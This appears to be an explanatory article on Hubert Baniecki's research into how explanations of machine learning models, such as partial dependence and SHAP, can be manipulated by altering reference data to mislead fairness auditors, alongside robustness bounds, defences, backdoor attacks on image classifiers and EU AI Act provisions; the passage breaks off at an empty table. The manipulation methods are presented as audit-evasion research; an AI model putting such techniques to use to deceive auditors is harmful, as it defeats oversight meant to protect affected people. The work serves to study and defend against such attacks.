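# Hubert Baniecki on trusting explainable AI in audits and regulation

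## What does Hubert Baniecki say about using AI explanations as evidence?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods describe why a machine learning model produces its outputs. Many models in banks and hospitals combine their inputs in ways too complicated for a person to follow, so developers, auditors and regulators use these methods to check whether a model relies on something it should not, such as a patient's sex. The explanation then serves as evidence, and Hubert Baniecki studies how easily someone can tamper with it.

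Baniecki holds that explanations are useful, but that people can manipulate them and nobody should rely on one without first checking it. He is a machine learning researcher at the University of Warsaw and works mostly with Przemyslaw Biecek, who heads the research group MI2.AI. Biecek's *AI is broken, and we are here to fix it* lists Baniecki's doctoral defence as expected in 2026. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, May 2026) also gives the Centre for Credible AI at Warsaw University of Technology as an affiliation.

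### Explanations and fairness metrics

A post-hoc explanation describes how a trained model behaves. A separate method computes it after training, without changing the model, by feeding the model inputs or examining its internals and summarising the results. The model might, for example, estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack from age, sex, resting blood pressure, maximum heart rate and a few other measurements.

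Some explanations concern a single prediction. Suppose the model gives one patient a risk of 70%, while its average over all patients is 50%. SHAP, a method that uses Shapley values from game theory to divide a prediction among the input features, might attribute 12 of the 20 extra points to blood pressure, 5 to age and 3 to sex. It calculates each feature's share by comparing the prediction with and without that feature, for every combination of the other features, and taking a weighted average of the differences. Models usually can't run with missing inputs, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from the reference data, which is the dataset used to compute the explanation and may differ from the training data.

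An auditor usually cares more about the model as a whole. Partial dependence is one of the most popular methods for that: it gives the model's average prediction when one feature is fixed at a chosen value and the others vary as in the data. For sex, the auditor takes the records of N patients, marks every one of them as female, runs the model on all of them and averages the results. Then the auditor does the same with every record marked as male. In symbols, for a value z:

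PD(z) = (1/N) × [f(patient 1 with sex = z) + … + f(patient N with sex = z)]

If the two averages are about equal, sex seems to make no difference on average. SHAP can also help explain a whole model if the sizes of a feature's shares are added up over many patients.

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a model treats different groups, without explaining its predictions. Suppose a clinic's model flags 40% of men and 30% of women for a follow-up appointment. The simplest metric, statistical parity, is the difference between the two rates, here 10 percentage points. Another, predictive equality, compares how often the model raises a false alarm in each group. Like partial dependence and SHAP, fairness metrics depend on the dataset as well as the model, so whoever supplies the dataset influences the result.

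### From a question to a warning about auditors

In *Adversarial Attacks on Explainable AI*, a short 2021 article for the data science site KDnuggets, Baniecki asked whether explainability methods are themselves black boxes, meaning systems whose workings the user cannot see. He reviewed experiments by other researchers. Dombrowski and colleagues had altered images so that the explanation changed but the model's prediction did not. Heo and colleagues had altered the neural network itself, which kept its accuracy while its explanations became uninformative or false. Baniecki reasoned that an explanation is a function of a model and some data, so changing either can change the explanation. He concluded that evaluating explanations should be required, just as people evaluate models. He did not say who should impose this requirement, and the article does not discuss audits or law.

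*Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021; published in conference proceedings in 2022) describes three parties involved with a heart-attack model. A developer builds the model, an auditor examines it with partial dependence, and the prediction recipients, here the patients, are affected by its predictions. The model is not supposed to take a patient's sex into account, although sex might be a valuable predictor.

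That last clause is the paper's only mention of a motive, but the incentive is easy to infer. A developer who removes sex from the model may lose accuracy, and one who keeps it may fail the audit. A developer can avoid both outcomes by keeping it and misleading the auditor.

In the scenario, the developer leaves the model unchanged but gives the auditor altered reference data. The resulting plot showed a value of about 0.5 for both sexes, so sex appeared not to matter, and the patients lost the protection the audit was meant to give them. Baniecki and colleagues also produced the opposite result, a plot that reached about 0.7 and would lead an auditor to suspect unfairness. They attribute this manipulation to the developer too, though a competitor seems more likely to attempt it. They note that auditors could also conceal a model's biased reasoning, and that researchers could use the same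 method to support a misleading account of a phenomenon.

Baniecki and colleagues write that this weakness can be called a "security breach" in critical domains, and that somebody may exploit it in regulated areas to deceive an auditor. They cautiously answer yes to the KDnuggets article's question, writing that explanations of black-box models "may be considered black-box themselves".

The authors acknowledge that their scenario rests on a strong assumption, namely that the developer is free to change the data and the auditor has no access to the original. An auditor who gathers patient records independently prevents this particular deception. The authors report no real case and say they hope nobody is doing this in practice. Their demonstration is therefore evidence that such a deception is possible, but not of how common it is.

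### The survey and its open legal questions

In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) extended the argument from one method to the field. Their survey, published in *Information Fusion* in 2024, covers more than 50 papers on attacks and defences. They write that whichever method an attacker picks, "the evidence of model predictions is in question here".

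Baniecki and Biecek treat fairness metrics as open to manipulation too. They cite Fukuchi and colleagues, who showed that a party can make a biased model look fair by selecting which data to sample. Baniecki and Biecek say that this possibility has "detrimental consequences when applied in audit and law enforcement", and call for metrics that withstand manipulation. They do not say whether "law enforcement" means the police or regulators enforcing rules on AI. Both readings are plausible, since five of the eight studies in their table on fairness metrics used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants reoffend.

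Baniecki and Biecek discuss law in only a few sentences at the very end of their paper, where they ask how research on these attacks fits with the EU's AI Act, the four-fifths rule and the right to explanation. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment regulation, regulators generally take it as a sign of discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most favoured group's rate. The clinic above, at 30% against 40%, has a ratio of 75% and would fall short if the rule covered clinics. Such a threshold makes a small manipulation worthwhile, since moving the ratio from 75% to 81% changes the verdict. The right to explanation is the idea that a person affected by an automated decision may demand an account of it.

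Baniecki and Biecek call the danger "XAI-washing". A company implies that its product uses XAI in order to pass some legal requirement, but the explanations are not authentic, perhaps because somebody crafted them with the methods the survey describes. The developer of the heart-attack model would be doing this if the law required the audit. Baniecki and Biecek write that these questions "are yet to be answered". They do not analyse any statute or claim that a manipulated explanation would satisfy one.

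### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act was still a proposal when the survey first appeared. It entered into force in August 2024, and its final text settles some of what the survey left open. Of the three articles that matter most here, the first two bind the provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the third binds the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which carries the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, the instructions for use must, "where applicable", describe the system's capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output" and include information that helps deployers interpret that output. When appropriate, the instructions must also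 report performance for specific groups of people, which is close to requiring fairness metrics. All of this information has to be "correct", so a provider who knowingly put a false explanation in the instructions would seem to break the rule. But "where applicable" appears to allow a system that offers no explanations at all.

Article 15 concerns accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* page mentions measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples, which are also the survey's main categories of attack. The overlap is limited because data poisoning in Article 15 means manipulating a model's training data, whereas the developer in the audit scenario changes only the reference data, which doesn't affect the model's performance. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025)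 identify legal shortcomings in these provisions and also read them as requiring resilience against disruptions of performance. Article 15 also makes the provider responsible for preventing attacks, but in Baniecki's scenario the provider is misleading the auditor.

Article 86 of the Act gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain decisions. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision about a person on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

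This is narrower than a right to see inside the model. A bank could perhaps comply by saying that a credit score counted heavily and that the applicant's income was too low, without computing SHAP values. Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness, but a heart-attack model sold as a medical device would ordinarily fall under Annex I, which lists product-safety laws and is not covered by Article 86. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, and EU or national law can restrict it.

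None of the three articles mentions SHAP, partial dependence or any other explanation method. They also set no test for whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A company can therefore choose the method, and these articles do not specify how an auditor should check the result.

As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 15 do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It postponed the high-risk rules in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which include both articles. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The transparency obligations that Data Protection Report's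 *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes as applicable from 2 August 2026 are a different set, in Chapter IV.

Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the provisions that the Omnibus postponed, so its original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page still shows that date. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, in section 1 of Chapter III. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

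### Baniecki's own explanation software

Baniecki also builds the kind of tools whose weaknesses he studies. He is the first author of dalex, a Python package for explaining models and measuring their fairness, and a co-author of shapiq, a package that estimates Shapley values and the interactions between features. dblp's *Hubert Baniecki* bibliography dates the papers on them to 2021 and 2024. dalex won the American Statistical Association's John M. Chambers software award in 2022, according to Baniecki's own list of *publications*. One of dalex's methods is partial dependence, and three of the package's five authors wrote the paper on fooling that method.

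That paper calls explanation methods "undeniably useful", and adds that people should not use them without critical thinking, just as they should not develop a model without extensive testing. The survey lists regulatory audit, model debugging and scientific discovery among the applications where explanations become useful.

There is also some evidence that explanations are useful. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek studied how people explore a model step by step with several complementary explanations, and found that this improved the accuracy and confidence of their decisions. People exploring a model this way have no reason to deceive themselves, but an auditor may be working with data that the developer chose. Greater confidence is then welcome only if the explanation is genuine.

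## Why can an explanation change when the model stays the same?

An explanation depends on the reference data as well as the model, so changing the data can change the explanation even when the model stays the same. Partial dependence is the clearest example because it averages the model's predictions, one for each record in the reference data. Replacing those records can change the average.

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, illustrate this with a model that has only two features. It outputs 1 when both have the same sign and 0 otherwise. If the first feature is positive, the output is 1 exactly when the second is positive too, so partial dependence equals the proportion of records with a positive second feature. Suppose the second feature is uniform on [a, b], meaning that every value between a and b is equally likely,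 with a below 0 and b above 0. Then:

- for a positive first feature, partial dependence = b/(b − a)
- for a negative first feature, partial dependence = −a/(b − a)

On [−1, 1] both values are 0.5, so the plot is flat and the first feature seems irrelevant, although flipping its sign flips every prediction. On [−1, 3] the values are 0.75 and 0.25, so a positive first feature seems to raise the output. On [−3, 1] the values swap, so a positive first feature seems to lower the output.

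All three plots are correct averages for their own reference data. The flat one can mislead an auditor even if nobody has tampered with the data, because two opposite effects cancel out. The other two mislead if the people in the reference data don't resemble those who will receive the predictions.

The example works because the features interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In a model that only adds up separate contributions, such as a linear regression, new reference data moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. Theorems in the same paper give an upper limit on how far the average can move for a given shift in the data.

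### The experiments on partial dependence

In the paper that introduced the heart-attack audit, Baniecki and colleagues call the dataset "a single point of failure". They measured how far they could shift a partial dependence curve by altering the reference data without changing the model or the plotted feature.

They used two prediction tasks. One was synthetic, with a known formula:

y = 10 sin(πX₁X₂) + 20(X₃ − 0.5)² + 10X₄ + 5X₅

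They plotted X₁, which interacts with X₂ inside the sine. In the other task, predicting heart disease from 13 features, they plotted age. Their score is the mean squared difference between the original curve and the altered one, after centring both so that shifting a curve up or down does not affect the score. A higher score means a more vulnerable explanation.

| Model | Synthetic data (score × 1,000) | Heart data (score × 1,000,000) |
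|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0 ± 0 | 2 ± 3 |
| Random forest | 152 ± 76 | 20 ± 5 |
| Gradient boosting | 127 ± 71 | 77 ± 28 |
| Nearest neighbours | 164 ± 61 | 133 ± 21 |
| Decision tree | 332 ± 172 | 798 ± 192 |
| Neural network | 269 ± 189 | 501 ± 52 |
| Support vector machine | 576 ± 580 | 451 ± 25 |

The two columns can't be compared because their scales differ. Each figure is a mean and standard deviation over only six attempts, and some of the standard deviations are very large, so the exact order of the models is uncertain. It is clearer that the explanations of linear models barely moved, while those of decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines moved most. The heart scores are also small in absolute terms. The largest is 0.000798, and its square root is about 0.03, so the curve in that case typically moved by about three percentage points of predicted risk.

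Vulnerability generally grew with model complexity. Gradient boosting builds a model by adding up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. On the heart data, its vulnerability score rose from 1 with 10 trees to 321 with 320 trees. A neural network with one layer of 8 neurons scored 11, and one with three layers of 128 neurons scored 134. When Baniecki and colleagues added eight features of pure noise before training, the larger network's score rose to 311.

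Random forests, which average many separately grown trees, were an exception. Their score fell from 62 with 10 trees to 13 with 320 on the heart data, and hardly changed on the synthetic data. The authors attribute the difference to the trade-off between bias and variance. Extra trees in a forest average out noise in the training data, whereas extra boosting rounds can fit more of it. They add that a model that is too simple can also be vulnerable. Width alone did little harm either. A network with a single layer of 128 neurons scored only 6 on the heart data, so model size is at best a rough guide to vulnerability.

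### How small a change misled the auditor

The audit example used a support vector machine. Baniecki and colleagues altered only three of the 13 features and left sex unchanged. This was enough to produce both misleading plots, the one that concealed the effect of sex and the one that raised suspicion.

To show how little the data had changed, they report the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how different two distributions are. If P is a feature's original distribution, Q is the altered one and M is the average of the two, then:

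JS(P, Q) = √( [KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M)] / 2 )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The mean distance for the altered features was 0.026 in the concealed case and 0.023 in the suspected case. For comparison, the distance for a yes/no feature would be about 0.026 if the share of "yes" went from 50% to between 53% and 54%.

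Altering two features, with mean distances of 0.027 and 0.021, made the predicted outcome appear either to rise or to fall with age. An auditor looking at a histogram of each feature would probably not notice the changes. However, these distances compare one feature at a time, so they are little help in detecting odd combinations of values in the altered records, such as a resting blood pressure that rarely goes with a particular heart rate.

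The study also used small datasets. The authors argue that practitioners often compute such explanations from 100 to 1,000 records, and that larger datasets might have seemed to exaggerate the results. They altered only continuous features, and they left out Adult and COMPAS, two standard datasets in fairness research, because those consist mainly of categories. The experiments therefore provide weaker evidence about audits of records made up mainly of categories, such as job title and marital status.

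### SHAP in a fairness audit

SHAP has the same weakness because it fills in missing features from the reference data. In the same-sign model, the output is 1 for a case where both features are positive. If the first feature is uniform on [−1, 1] in the reference data and independent of the second, the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for SHAP to divide between the features. If the second feature is also uniform on [−1, 1], each feature gets 0.25. If it is uniform on [−1, 3] instead, the first gets 0.375 and the second 0.125. The first feature now looks three times as important as the second, although the model, the case and the average output have not changed.

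Baniecki and Biecek (2022), in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, showed that someone can deliberately change a SHAP explanation by altering the data while the model stays the same. Their method works for any type of model, and they demonstrated it on tabular data in healthcare and finance tasks. They present it both as a warning about adversaries and as a way to check how stable an explanation is.

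In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022), Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues then tested SHAP in a more demanding audit. Their auditor already has the model's outputs for everyone in the company's dataset and can see that one group fares worse. The company replies that the gap comes from acceptable features, such as physical strength in a job that involves heavy lifting, not from sex itself. To check this, the auditor uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features. For privacy reasons, the company gives the auditor only a sample of full records, and the company chooses which ones.

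All the records in the sample are genuine, so the deception lies entirely in which ones were chosen. In 46 attacks on four datasets, the share of the gap that SHAP attributed to the sensitive feature shrank by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and on a bank marketing dataset, and by about 50% on Adult and on a dataset of US communities. In one example on Adult, gender had the most negative share before the attack and ranked sixth after it. The gap between the groups remained, but SHAP now attributed it to other features.

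The auditor ran two statistical tests to see whether the sample was random. One compared the whole distribution of model outputs with that of the full dataset, and the other compared the averages. The tests consistently failed to detect the fraud. This is worse for auditors than the partial dependence result, because here the auditor had the full dataset's outputs to compare with the sample's. But the company in the experiment knew which tests to expect and selected records that would pass them, and both tests examine only the model's outputs. The experiment doesn't show that the samples would also pass a close inspection of the records themselves.

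Baniecki and Biecek's method did much worse under the same tests. Laberge and colleagues found that the auditor soon detected it on the marketing and communities data. On Adult, the auditor detected it less often, but the method reduced the sensitive feature's share by at most about 15%, even after two and a half hours of computing. They point out that the method ignores correlations between features, so it can produce unrealistic records. This suggests that an auditor with access to more data would detect the manipulation more easily than the small Jensen-Shannon distances in the earlier paper made it seem.

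### Instability without an adversary

Explanations also change when nobody intends to deceive, sometimes because of routine data preparation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, a 2025 paper, shows that grouping ages into bands, or encoding race in a particular way, can change how important a feature appears in a SHAP explanation. An adversary could use this to hide discrimination, but a developer could also hide it by accident.

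Random sampling can also change an explanation. In the same-sign model with the second feature uniform on [−1, 1], the true partial dependence is 0.5, but a random sample of 100 records could give an estimate anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.6. SHAP values also vary with the sample, and their calculation also has to be approximated. With 16 features, an exact calculation for each feature would need 32,768 combinations of the other 15.

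Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP explanations vary between runs. They used five types of model and four datasets, two with about 45,000 records and two with fewer than 1,000. Keeping the trained model and the person fixed, they ran SHAP five times, each time with a new sample of 100 reference records, and compared every pair of runs. In one example, a model refuses a loan with high confidence. The first run lists the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons, while the second lists savings, checking account status and credit history.

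Hwang and colleagues found substantial disagreement across datasets and models, even for confident predictions. The numerical shares often changed only slightly, but a small change can reorder features with similar shares, and people usually read explanations as ranked lists. On the larger datasets, rerunning SHAP generally caused more disagreement than retraining the model, but on the smaller ones it generally caused less. The researchers could not fully control SHAP's internal randomness, so they don't attribute all the variation from reruns to the reference sample.

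Baniecki is the first author of "compress then explain", a method that picks a more representative set of reference records. Hwang and colleagues found that it can reduce differences in the size of the shares, but that the rankings remained about as unstable as with random sampling. Larger samples seem to help, but they require a lot of computation. One run covering 9,000 people, with only 100 reference records, took about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU.

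Small changes to the input can also change an explanation. In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) used four fairness datasets and generated plausible counterfactuals for each person, which are slightly altered records that get a different decision. They then measured how far each feature's share moved. They kept the reference data the same and report that small, realistic changes can cause large shifts. Some of that movement is what a faithful explanation should show, because SHAP's shares have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

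In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations of text classifiers change even when the predicted label does not. Instead of SHAP, they used a simpler method that deletes one word at a time and records how much the model's confidence drops. They altered the texts by adding typos, deleting or shuffling words, substituting synonyms, or translating into German and back. Across 64,800 cases, the most important word changed 47% of the time for BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, and 12.5% of the time for four newer and much larger ones. When they counted only cases where the predicted label stayed the same, the rate hardly fell for the older models and fell only slightly for the newer ones.

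Deleting words changed the top word in 83% of cases for the older models, which is partly unavoidable because the edit may remove the top word itself. Synonyms and back-translation changed it in only about 3%. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was also the most stable, with the top word changing in 8.3% of cases. The partial dependence experiments generally showed the opposite pattern, although they altered the reference data rather than the input.

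Retraining can also change an explanation, though the model is then no longer the same. When two features are strongly correlated, chance in training can decide which one the model relies on. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the most important feature changed between training runs in 68% of 77 public datasets. But feature rankings can also be stable across runs. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) compared SHAP rankings from different training runs on elite football data. The average correlation was 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks, where 1 means an identical order.

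## What can be guaranteed about an explanation, and how can it be tested?

Stability measurements, such as those in the football study, cover only the runs somebody tried. A robustness guarantee is stronger because it is a proven upper limit on how much an explanation can vary under a stated change. In 2024, Baniecki and colleagues proved such limits for partial dependence and two related methods.

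### Limits when the data change

For partial dependence the limit is:

|PD(z) − PD′(z)| ≤ 2B × TV(P, P′)

PD(z) is computed from the original reference data and PD′(z) from the altered data. B is the largest absolute value a prediction can have, which is 1 for a model that predicts probabilities. P and P′ are the original and altered distributions of all the features except the plotted one, which partial dependence replaces with z.

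TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the distributions have densities p and p′, it equals half the area between the two curves:

TV(P, P′) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − p′(x)| dx

Partial dependence is an average, so the change in it is the integral of f × (p − p′), where f is the model's prediction and p and p′ are the two densities. This can't exceed the integral of |f| × |p − p′|, in which positive and negative parts no longer cancel. Since |f| is at most B, that integral is at most B times the area between the densities, which equals 2B × TV.

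In the same-sign model, changing the second feature from uniform on [−1, 1] to uniform on [−1, 3] raised partial dependence by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75, for a positive first feature. The first density is 0.5 between −1 and 1, and the second is 0.25 between −1 and 3. They differ by 0.25 over a total length of 4, so the area between them is 1 and the distance, which is half that area, is 0.5. With B = 1, the theorem limits the change to 1. This limit is uninformative here because predictions lie between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.5 can't move by more than 0.5. Baniecki and colleagues add this second limit to their bound.

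Subtracting 0.5 from every prediction halves the bound for any model that predicts probabilities, though the paper does not do this. Both averages fall by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same, while B falls to 0.5.

Even with the halved bound, an auditor can rule out a shift of more than five percentage points only if the total variation distance is at most 0.05. This distance covers all the other features jointly, so an auditor can't calculate it from a histogram of each feature. Suppose a dataset has two yes/no features, each "yes" for half the people. If the two always agree in the original data and always disagree in the altered data, both histograms stay the same, but the distance is 1. The small single-feature distances in the heart-attack experiment therefore don't imply a small bound. Estimating the joint distance from a few hundred records is difficult,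 and Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are prone to error.

The paper covers two alternatives to partial dependence that handle correlated features better. For age 80, partial dependence includes records that pair that age with heart rates only a young person could reach. Conditional dependence, one of the alternatives, averages only over patients who are actually about 80. The same limit applies to it, except that P and P′ describe the other features among those patients.

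The accumulated local effects method divides the range of ages into narrow intervals. For the patients in each interval, it calculates the average change in the prediction when age moves from the lower end to the upper end. It then adds up these changes, starting from the youngest age, to produce the curve. The limit for this curve depends on how steeply predictions can change, and is looser at ages further from the youngest. The theorem assumes that this steepness has a maximum, so it doesn't cover decision trees, whose predictions jump.

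### Limits when the model changes

If someone replaces the model but keeps the same reference data, partial dependence changes by at most the largest difference between the two models' predictions. Baniecki and colleagues take this result from work by Lin, Covert and Lee on explanations of single predictions. The largest difference is taken over all inputs for partial dependence, including impossible ones, but only over realistic inputs for conditional dependence.

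Two models can make the same predictions for every real patient but different ones for an 80-year-old with the heart rate of a 20-year-old. A test on real patients would miss this difference, but the models' partial dependence plots could differ greatly because they include predictions for such artificial records. SHAP also fills in records artificially, so it has a similar weakness. Baniecki and Biecek's survey describes an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a biased model looked fair under SHAP because it behaved differently on artificial records.

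### What the limits offer an auditor

Baniecki and colleagues do not apply their theorems to audits, but the limits seem to help only an auditor who can compare the supplied data and model with the real ones. Every limit depends on a distance between the original and the altered data, or between two models. The auditor of the heart-attack model has only the altered records and can't calculate this distance, so they would have to trust any figure the developer reported.

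An auditor who has the original data and model can recompute the explanation. The limits seem more useful for questions about data that don't exist yet, such as how much a plot could change if next year's patients differ from this year's by a given amount.

Cryptography may help when the auditor can't see the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that keeps its model secret and could therefore use one model for decisions and another for explanations. In the proposed system, the company first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, it supplies a proof that it computed the explanation correctly from the committed model. The explanation comes from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one person's record. For neural networks and standard LIME, producing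 a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

The proof shows that the company followed the method, but the method may still describe the model badly. In this case, LIME generates its own points around the record, whereas partial dependence and SHAP need reference data. A similar proof for those methods would also have to show that the data were genuine, since a correct calculation on altered records would pass.

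### Stability in experiments

The theorems describe the worst case. To test how explanations behave in practice, Baniecki and colleagues used datasets and pretrained neural networks from OpenXAI, a public benchmark for explanation methods. They started with three datasets, on loan repayment, diabetes and a synthetic task. In each, they explained three features of low, medium and high importance. They altered two other features, either with random noise or with the search method from their earlier work on fooling partial dependence.

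On the diabetes data, the search could drastically change the explanation in most cases. On the synthetic data, it was often hard to change the explanation much. The synthetic result is only moderately reassuring, because the search may miss the most damaging change.

In the experiment, partial dependence was on average more robust to altered data than conditional dependence. This may be because conditional dependence averages over fewer records, so each altered record has more influence, but the experiment didn't test this. An auditor who switches to conditional dependence for its better guarantee against a changed model may therefore be more exposed to changed data.

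In a second experiment, Baniecki and colleagues tested whether explanations change when they should. Using six datasets, they added random noise to the networks' weights, one layer after another, which gradually destroys what a network has learned. Partial and conditional dependence changed as expected. Accumulated local effects, which the researchers call "robust (here, in a bad way)", often changed far less, even when the noise had clearly reduced the model's accuracy.

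This kind of stability is a fault because the explanation is supposed to describe the model. If a working model and a badly damaged one produce almost the same plot, an auditor can learn little about either from it. Robustness alone doesn't make a method useful, since a method that drew the same curve for every model would be perfectly robust.

Accumulated local effects also need more data. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) used simulated data to measure how far estimated curves fall from the true effect. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the 2024 theorems. For partial dependence, doubling the number of records halves the variance due to limited reference data, but accumulated local effects need enough records in every interval.

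One of their tests used 1,250 records generated from the same synthetic formula as the earlier partial dependence experiments, and a boosting model tuned to overfit. The researchers computed the curves for X₁ either from a held-out fifth of the records or by averaging over five different splits of the data. Averaging reduced the total variance from 4.66 to 0.66 for accumulated local effects, and from 0.11 to 0.05 for partial dependence.

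Heiß and colleagues also examine whether to compute explanations from training data or held-out data, a question the survey left open. For these two methods, using training data caused negligible bias, and the larger sample usually made it the better choice. They leave for future work the case where the reference data follow a different distribution from the training data, as happens when a developer alters the reference data.

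### Defences and the attacks they miss

Baniecki and Biecek's survey describes several kinds of defence against attacks on explanations. The simplest is to average the explanations from several methods. Rieger and Hansen found that when an attacker targets only one method, the average stays close to the original explanation. An attacker who knows about the averaging might target the average instead. Baniecki and Biecek say nobody had yet explored attacks designed to get around a defence in explainable AI.

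Some versions of SHAP and LIME address the weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited by generating artificial records that look more like real ones. Another defence detects abnormal records and removes them before computing the explanation. In experiments, these changes protected against the attack or at least partly uncovered the hidden bias.

A developer can also use regularised training so that small changes to a neural network's input barely affect the explanation. One version also made the predictions harder to attack, though such training can require much more computation. Regularised training protects a developer against outsiders but offers an auditor little protection against a dishonest developer, because the developer controls the training.

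Certified explanations come with a proof that no misleading explanation exists within a stated range of inputs or model weights. Of these defences, they are the closest to the 2024 theorems, but they mostly cover explanations of single predictions. Only two of the 21 works in the survey's table of defences cover explanations of a whole model, the kind auditors usually need.

Human judgement is not a dependable defence against manipulated explanations either. The survey cites an experiment by Schneider and colleagues in which 140 people judged whether a model had classified film reviews correctly, and manipulated explanations deceived many of them.

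Baniecki and Biecek list four kinds of attack that the defences did not clearly address:

- backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on
- data poisoning, which in the survey includes altering the reference data
- attacks specific to language models
- attacks on concept-based explanations, which relate predictions to human concepts, such as stripes for "zebra"

The second of these includes the heart-attack audit. The list was current when the survey appeared, and later work may have dealt with some of these attacks.

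### Newer guarantees

Much of the newer work on guarantees concerns small changes to the input. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify individual pixels in explanations of image classifiers. They add random noise to an image many times and check whether a pixel consistently ranks among the most important ones. If it does, they can guarantee with high statistical confidence that it will still count as important in the averaged explanation after any change to the image below a certain size limit. In most of their tests, the limit was small enough that changing a single colour value by 0.10 on the model's input scale would reach it.

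They tested 12 explanation methods on five image classifiers. Most of the methods that trace the output back through the network received almost no certificates when applied directly to the input image. Two of them did very well at the network's last layer, but only because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. When the researchers put four images side by side, these two methods located the right one no better than chance. As with accumulated local effects, these explanations were stable because they contained little information about what the model was doing.

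The certificates assume a fixed model and explanation method, so they don't apply if a developer swaps either. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) studies another kind of stability, which is whether the prediction stays the same when a few more features are added to those the explanation selected. It criticises an earlier certificate of this kind as too conservative and dependent on smoothing, and offers guarantees that hold with a stated probability.

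Formal explanations provide guarantees about the decision itself. *FAME* (2026) looks for a minimal set of features that is sufficient for a neural network's prediction. As long as those features keep their values, the prediction stays the same however the others vary within a stated range. If the set for one patient leaves out sex, and the range includes both sexes, this proves that changing the patient's recorded sex alone would not change the prediction. A small SHAP value for sex would not prove this. However, the proof covers only that patient, and it must use the model that the clinic runs.

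*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a reliability metric instead of a proof. One of its four axioms requires explanations to stay stable under small changes that are not designed to mislead. Another requires that importance not shift arbitrarily between two features that carry the same information. The metric could help an auditor spot the accidental instability that Hwang and colleagues measured, but a good score would not rule out a deliberate attack.

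Research on backdoors has also progressed, mostly by finding new weaknesses. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) attacked image classifiers designed to be interpretable, which compare parts of an image with stored examples. In a skin cancer classifier with 85% accuracy, a hidden trigger changed the diagnosis while the explanation stayed the same or pointed to something else. They also discuss concept bottleneck models as a possible defence. These models predict named concepts, then use them to choose the class.

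### Agreement with human experts

Researchers can also test an explanation by comparing it with what an expert considers important. For chest X-rays, radiologists outline the diseased area, and researchers check whether the explanation highlights the same place. Saporta and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that popular methods often missed the area. They concluded that doctors could not rely on these methods.

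Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, argue that comparing explanations with radiologists' outlines mainly tests the model. They trained a neural network to recognise lung conditions, then made two more versions of it, one trained so that its explanations would fall inside the outlines and the other so that they would fall outside. They explained all three versions with the same method, Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that matter to a prediction.

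The table shows results for a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) and a widened central chest area (enlarged cardiomediastinum). AUC measures how well the model separates patients with the condition from those without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hit rate is the share of images in which the explanation's strongest point falls inside the outline.

| Version of the model | Collapsed lung: AUC | Collapsed lung: hit rate | Widened chest area: AUC | Widened chest area: hit rate |
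|---|---|---|---|---|
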